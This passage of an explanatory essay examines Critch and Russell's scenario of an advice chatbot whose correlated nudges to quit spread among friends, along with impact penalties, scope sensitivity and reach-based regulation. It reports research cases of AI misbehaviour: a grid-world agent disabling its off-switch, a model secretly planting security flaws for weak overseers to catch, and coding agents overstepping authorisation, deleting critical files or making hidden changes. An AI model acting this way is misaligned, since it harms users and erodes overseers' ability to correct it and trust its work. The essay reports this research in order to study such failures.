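The same transcripts also show variety. One participant received praise in 24% of the chatbot's turns and another in 73%, and a little under half of participants received at least one challenge while the rest received none. Personal information can also make advice more varied, since a system that knows one user has savings and another has debts may reasonably advise them differently. But the figures for praise and challenges only measure the chatbot's manner. Neither trial was designed to test how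 often people in similar situations received the same recommendation, which the story depends on.

Correlated advice is dangerous when it is fine for one person but bad if everybody takes it, or when it contains a mistake whose effects would otherwise have stayed small. It can also do good, as when every copy tells people to sleep more.

### What a beta test of strangers can't show

In Critch and Russell's story, the beta test "didn't recruit whole groups of friends", so it didn't show how people behave when their friends also use the bot. Statisticians call the underlying problem interference between participants, meaning that one person's outcome depends on the treatment other people receive. For example, an unvaccinated person is safer when the neighbours are vaccinated, so a trial that vaccinates scattered individuals misses part of the benefit. Testing the advice bot on scattered individuals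 similarly misses the part of the harm that depends on friends using it too.

An invented example shows how large that part can be. In a closed group of five friends, each person quits only if they and at least two of the other four are considering it. Without the bot, each considers it with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of a person's four friends are considering it is then 1.4%, and the chance that the person quits is 5% of that, or 0.07%.

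Suppose the bot raises the probability that its user considers quitting from 5% to 30%. A tester whose friends don't use the bot quits with probability 30% × 1.4%, or 0.42%. In a beta test of 1,000 people from separate friend groups, about four would quit. The makers might have expected one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. If all five friends use the bot, however, the chance that at least two of the other four are considering quitting rises to 34.8%. Each person then quits with probability 30% × 34.8%, or 10.4%, about 25 times the rate in the beta test.

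| Who uses the bot | Users who quit | Non-users who quit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.07% |
| One of the five friends | 0.42% | 0.24% |
| Each friend, with a 50% chance | 4.3% | 0.72% |
| All five friends | 10.4% | – |

The effect on non-users matters as much as the jump to 10.4%. When a tester starts thinking about quitting, the tester's friends become more likely to quit too, even though they have never used the bot. About two thirds of the extra departures caused by one tester's use of the bot occur among the tester's four friends, whom the beta test doesn't track.

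At the story's level of adoption (about half of young adults), users quit six times as often as non-users, the same ratio as between testers and non-testers in unaffected groups. A researcher who compared users with non-users after the bot's release would therefore see nothing new, even though 2.5% of everyone would be quitting, about 36 times as many as before the bot existed. This comparison misses most of the rise because the bot also affects non-users. If users were concentrated in particular groups of friends, as they probably would be for a product that spreads by recommendation, the overall rate would be about 5.3%.

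These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If one friend's support were enough, universal use would produce only about four times the beta test's rate, but if it took three friends, the rate would be more than 170 times as high. If the bot raised the probability of considering quitting only from 5% to 10%, 0.14% of lone testers would quit, compared with 0.52% of people in groups where everyone used it. Given the small effects in the career trial, this weaker influence is easier to believe. Real friends also tend to have the same bad employer or dull course, so they would often think of leaving at the same time even without the bot, and it would make less difference than the example suggests.

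Friends can also talk each other out of quitting. The example includes only friends who are considering quitting themselves, but a friend who says "you have rent to pay" may have more influence. As more people quit, short-staffed employers might also raise pay or improve conditions to keep the rest, which would slow the spread of quitting.

The friends can influence each other only if they know what the others are thinking. In RAND's survey, 63% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. People who keep these conversations private can't compare the advice they got, but they could still tell their friends that they were thinking of leaving. Secrecy would then make matters worse, because a person who hears the same idea from three friends will take it as three separate judgements, when all three friends may have got it from one system.

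Neither trial can show whether friends amplify a chatbot's advice, because both assigned individuals to a chatbot or a comparison group. Nor was either designed to count resignations or departures from college. The Pew and RAND surveys measured how many people seek advice from chatbots, not what they do afterwards. So none of this work documents the population-wide rise in quitting described in the story, and none of it could have ruled one out. To detect such a rise, researchers would need to compare whole campuses or towns where many young people use the same chatbot with others where few do. Official unemployment figures could miss much of the rise, because they leave out people who quit and then stop looking for work.

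## Limiting impact and adjusting to scale: the proposed remedies

Critch and Russell propose three remedies for Type 2 harms: professional standards that encourage developers to predict large effects, limits on what an AI system may influence, and systems that act differently depending on how many copies are running. Researchers have made some progress on the limits, but mostly for single systems doing single tasks. Adjusting to scale is the least developed remedy, though it would help most with the advice chatbot, which does its damage through a great many conversations that are each nearly harmless.

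### What a professional standard could require

Critch and Russell write only one sentence about professional standards and ethics, giving them "a major role to play" in encouraging developers to predict and avoid such outcomes. Under such a standard, the makers of the advice bot in their story might have written down, before releasing it, how many users they expected and what they would do if ten times as many arrived. They might also have recruited groups of friends for the beta test, or released the bot in one city and watched for effects on jobs and colleges. In their discussion of Type 4, Critch and Russell add that companies with many users could keep accounts of how they affect those users' well-being.

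No standard will make developers good at predicting how widely their systems will be used. Even OpenAI's staff badly underestimated the demand for ChatGPT, so planning for a wrong estimate would probably help more than improving the estimate. Standards are also harder to enforce for AI than in medicine, where a doctor who ignores the rules can lose a licence. Anyone can publish a chatbot without a licence, and the developers most likely to be surprised by success, such as hobbyists, have the weakest ties to any professional body.

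### Keeping a system out of protected areas

An impact restriction bars an AI system from influencing certain features of society. For the advice bot, the unemployment rate would be an obvious feature to protect. The bot could still help people cope with stress, but it would have to predict whether its advice would significantly affect employment, and avoid advice that would.

Critch and Russell describe two ways to build such a restriction. In model-based control, the system uses an internal representation of the world to predict the impact of each possible action before choosing one. In model-free control, a trusted outside source measures the impact and sends the result to the system as a signal, and the system learns from experience which actions raise or lower the measured impact. They compare this to social boundaries such as "mind your own business", which people can respect without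 hearing the reasons.

For the advice bot, a statistics office could supply the signal by reporting how many people leave their jobs each month. But the figures would arrive weeks after the conversations and would mix the effects of millions of conversations with those of everything else in the economy. A single copy of the bot could learn almost nothing from the figures about which advice to avoid.

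Model-based control avoids the delay but requires a lot of knowledge. Critch and Russell point out that doctors, lawyers and therapists, who also have unusual power over other people, need long training and immersion in a professional culture to learn what they may properly influence. This often takes at least an amateur knowledge of life outside their field. A therapist, for example, has some idea of what losing a salary does to a family. Critch and Russell conclude that it may be very hard for advanced AI systems to learn to limit their impact reliably.

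### Two measures of impact

Either kind of control requires defining impact as a number. Two of the definitions that Critch and Russell cite come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The designers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changes its surroundings, so that it will cause a disruption only for a large enough reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that should break eggs to make an omelette but should not break a vase to save a few steps.

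Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world:

d(s; b) = (1/n) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state, and x runs through all n possible states. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale of 0 (impossible) to 1. The "max" sets any gain to zero, so only losses count.

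Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend. Each vase can be intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

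Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how much reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a scaled penalty:

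R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. λ sets how cautious the agent is. Turner and colleagues reason that an action that disrupts many arbitrary goals will probably also disrupt the goal the designers should have set. Their penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes much more able to pursue other goals.

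The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because that would have changed the starting state. When the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, an agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed without the agent.

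Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a revised version of their paper, and both measures then avoided the bad behaviour in all three of their main environments. In Turner and colleagues' five environments, attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome every time, even though the auxiliary goals were random. Relative reachability, tested with the older baseline that assumes the agent never acted, failed in two of them. The agent disabled its off-switch in one and put the vase back in the other. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass with their baseline and two-way penalty, so the result favours those design choices more than their measure.

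The agents that passed every test had a perfect model of their tiny worlds, but a chatbot's designers cannot give it a perfect model of the labour market. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by trying eight values and checking a performance score hidden from the agent. The designers of a real system would have no such score for harms they had not thought of.

### From grid worlds to language models

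In 2023, Critch and Russell called these measures preliminary and noted that nobody had applied them to natural-language systems. That changed with *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), which extended attainable utility preservation to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings and offered the theory as guidance for language-model assistants. In Nayebi's scheme, low impact ranks below obedience, a working off-switch and honesty, but above the agent's ordinary task. He proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent with these priorities stays open to human correction.

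*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied a related penalty to language models. A model wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, and in about half the cases it was secretly instructed to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Weaker models scored the patches, and the penalty grew as a patch's scores moved away from those of a minimal patch. Without the penalty, the system chose a flawed patch 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5% flawed patches, it met the target exactly but solved only 14.3% of the problems.

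Their method resembles model-free control, because outside overseers supply the signal. It becomes less cautious after each harmless result and more cautious after a harmful one. If no single conversation with the advice bot looked harmful, the bot would grow steadily less cautious as it spread, when it should become more cautious.

Other research has tested whether language-model agents stay within their allowed domain. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding products harmless tasks in 500 scenarios. Some agents asked to tidy a folder, for example, deleted the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In a set of paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what the user had authorised, but it did so in 17.1% of them when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. Three products that act without asking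 overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for one that asks before continuing. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made unintended changes to code in up to 59% of cases while appearing to complete their tasks.

This fits Critch and Russell's expectation that systems would struggle to learn what they are allowed to influence, and suggests that explicit boundaries work better than leaving a system to infer them. A user can list the files an agent may touch, but nobody could give an advice bot a similar list of the social consequences it is allowed to cause, and in a Type 2 case the makers have not foreseen the important ones.

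### Many small impacts

Suppose the advice bot's designers allow each conversation to raise the user's chance of resigning by at most 1 percentage point. A typical conversation about work raises it by 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the limit. One such conversation with each of 20 million people still causes 20,000 resignations.

A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the right limit for one conversation depends on how many others are taking place. To keep the total below 5,000, the designers would have to allow only 0.00025 resignations per conversation. If the bot had 20,000 users instead of 20 million, the same limit would hold the total to five, and the bot would withhold useful advice for almost no benefit.

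The stepwise baseline makes matters worse, because each copy would compare its advice with what would happen if it stayed silent while every other copy kept giving advice. A copy advising the fourth member of a group of friends would assume that the other three were already thinking of leaving, although the bot had suggested it to them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar flaw with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

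One could instead treat all the copies as a single agent and compare the world with one in which nobody had released the bot. That would measure the copies' total impact, but it would also bring back the incentive to undo good work. The bot could reduce its measured impact by persuading people to return to jobs they had been right to leave, just as the agent put the vase back on the belt.

Attainable utility preservation has a more basic problem here because it tracks what the agent could still achieve, and a chatbot can serve its next user equally well whether or not the last one resigned. The penalty would reflect the resignation only if one of the auxiliary goals concerned employment, and designers who included such a goal would already have partly foreseen the harm.

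### A million lunch breaks

Scope sensitivity means that a system adjusts its behaviour to how many copies of it are running and where. Critch and Russell give the example of a bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, where the person has a relaxing walk. If a million copies each persuade someone to go at the same time, the park becomes terribly crowded.

Suppose the park can take 40,000 extra visitors, a million copies each advise one person, and everybody follows the advice. Each copy should then suggest the park with probability 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 4%. If only half the people followed the advice, the right probability would be 8%.

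Chance variation is a minor problem at this scale. If the copies choose independently, the number of visitors has a standard deviation of about 196, so the park would be slightly over capacity about half the time. Lowering the probability to 3.9% leaves a margin of about five standard deviations, which makes overcrowding extremely unlikely. Mistaken assumptions are a much bigger problem, as the table shows for copies that all use 4%.

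| Situation | Extra visitors |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | About 40,000 |
| Twice as many copies are running as each one assumes | About 80,000 |
| Three companies, each with a million copies, all plan to use the whole park | About 120,000 |
| All the copies share one random draw | A million on one day in 25, otherwise none |

Each copy therefore needs information about how many others are giving advice at the same hour and how much room the park has, as well as some coordination with rival chatbots. Critch and Russell ask for at least a rough count of the copies. This requires some communication between the copies, perhaps through human overseers responsible for limiting the size of a beta test.

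Resignations are harder to ration than lunch breaks because nobody knows how many a country can absorb, and because random selection would be unfair. Someone sent to a different park loses little, but a bot that supported a random 4% of the people with good reasons to quit would fail the rest. As its user numbers grew, the bot would do better to require stronger reasons before suggesting anything drastic, in keeping with Critch and Russell's view that widely used systems should typically act more conservatively. It would also need to know which users were friends, since advising five friends is riskier than advising five strangers, and this would mean collecting data on the friendships of people who came to talk about stress.

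### Copies that nobody can count

The bot in the story could do none of this, because its makers can neither count nor update copies that run offline. They could build in a cautious guess at the number of copies before release, but this would be wasteful if they guessed wrong. If each copy assumed that a million were running when there were only 10,000, together the copies would send just 400 people to a park with room for all 10,000 users. Users could also remove the restriction, since the code is open.

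A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a better position because it can count conversations and change every copy's behaviour at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But it sees only its own share of the market, and it knows much more about what people ask than about what they do afterwards.

Anthropic runs its Claude models this way. In its 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, it lists scale and correlation among the differences between Claude and a human professional. Copies of one model share weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. Anthropic also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. A model could do this without a count of its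 copies, even offline. This would help the advice bot identify "get some distance" as risky general advice, but it can't produce the 4% for Central Park, which depends on actual numbers.

### Advice that helps each user and harms the whole

Even a company able to count its copies may have little reason to hold them back. According to *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that relying on common algorithmic advice can benefit each person and still reduce total welfare. For example, if every employer replaces its own imperfect judgement with the same slightly better ranking program, each may choose better than before, but a good candidate whom the program underrates is then underrated by every employer. Later work by Kleinberg and others showed that in matching markets, where people compete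 for places such as jobs, self-interested choices can cut total welfare to half of what is achievable, but no lower.

Thejaswi and colleagues found a similar conflict in a mathematical model of writing style. Writers may imitate a shared AI model more than is best for everyone, because they ignore the value others get from variety. The same conflict would arise in Central Park. If a million copies of one chatbot held back from sending people there, a rival chatbot with 10,000 users could send them all to a park that was only a little too full, and people would prefer the rival. The park would become unbearable only when other companies did the same.

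*On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) suggests that personalising advice does not solve the problem, since it can make a population more uniform than a single message does. In the paper's model, each person's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. At every step, it becomes a mixture of the neighbours' opinions and the effect of a recommendation, which weakens as the recommendation gets further from the person's current opinion. Sending everyone the same strong recommendation can leave the group further from the target than a mild one would, whereas recommendations adjusted to each person's current opinion bring everybody to the target from any starting point.

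In the model, separate advisers can carry out the personalised strategy without a central controller, as long as they share one number, people's sensitivity to recommendations. This is encouraging for scope sensitivity, because copies of a chatbot might likewise need to share very little. But Grünter and colleagues modelled how to move people towards one opinion, not how to divide limited space between them, and they tested the model on a simulated network of 20 people. For the park, the copies would have to share how many of them there are, which changes constantly.

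### Rules triggered by reach

If competition discourages companies from holding back, regulators could require restraint from those with the most users. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties, including yearly assessments of risks to society, on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine, but one privately discussing whether a user should leave a job is harder to classify as either a search engine or a platform, and a program running offline on someone's own computer isn't an online service.

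The advice bot might also have too few users to meet the threshold. The EU has roughly 50 million people in their twenties, so a bot used by half of them would have about 25 million users, well short of the required 45 million unless many people of other ages also used it.

The EU's AI Act also refers to reach, defining systemic risk partly as "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach", where "their" refers to general-purpose AI models. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) quotes the full definition, along with a passage stating that such risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. But the definition covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a small model built only to talk about stress could fall outside it however popular it became.

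Rules based on user numbers or actual reach take effect only after a product has grown, when a Type 2 harm may already be well under way. The AI Act's definition also includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to society, which could in principle justify earlier action, but the makers in a Type 2 case by definition did not expect a major impact.

Regulators could instead use a trigger that applies before release. In their discussion of Type 1, Critch and Russell mention a proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, that companies report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters. This would catch the largest developers early, but probably not the makers of a chatbot small enough to run on a laptop. Critch and Russell also argue that algorithms will eventually need to be regulated like food and drugs. Drug makers must test a new medicine before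 they sell it, however few customers they expect, and a similar rule would cover the advice bot. But a compulsory trial would miss the harm, as the makers' own test did, unless it enrolled whole groups of friends.
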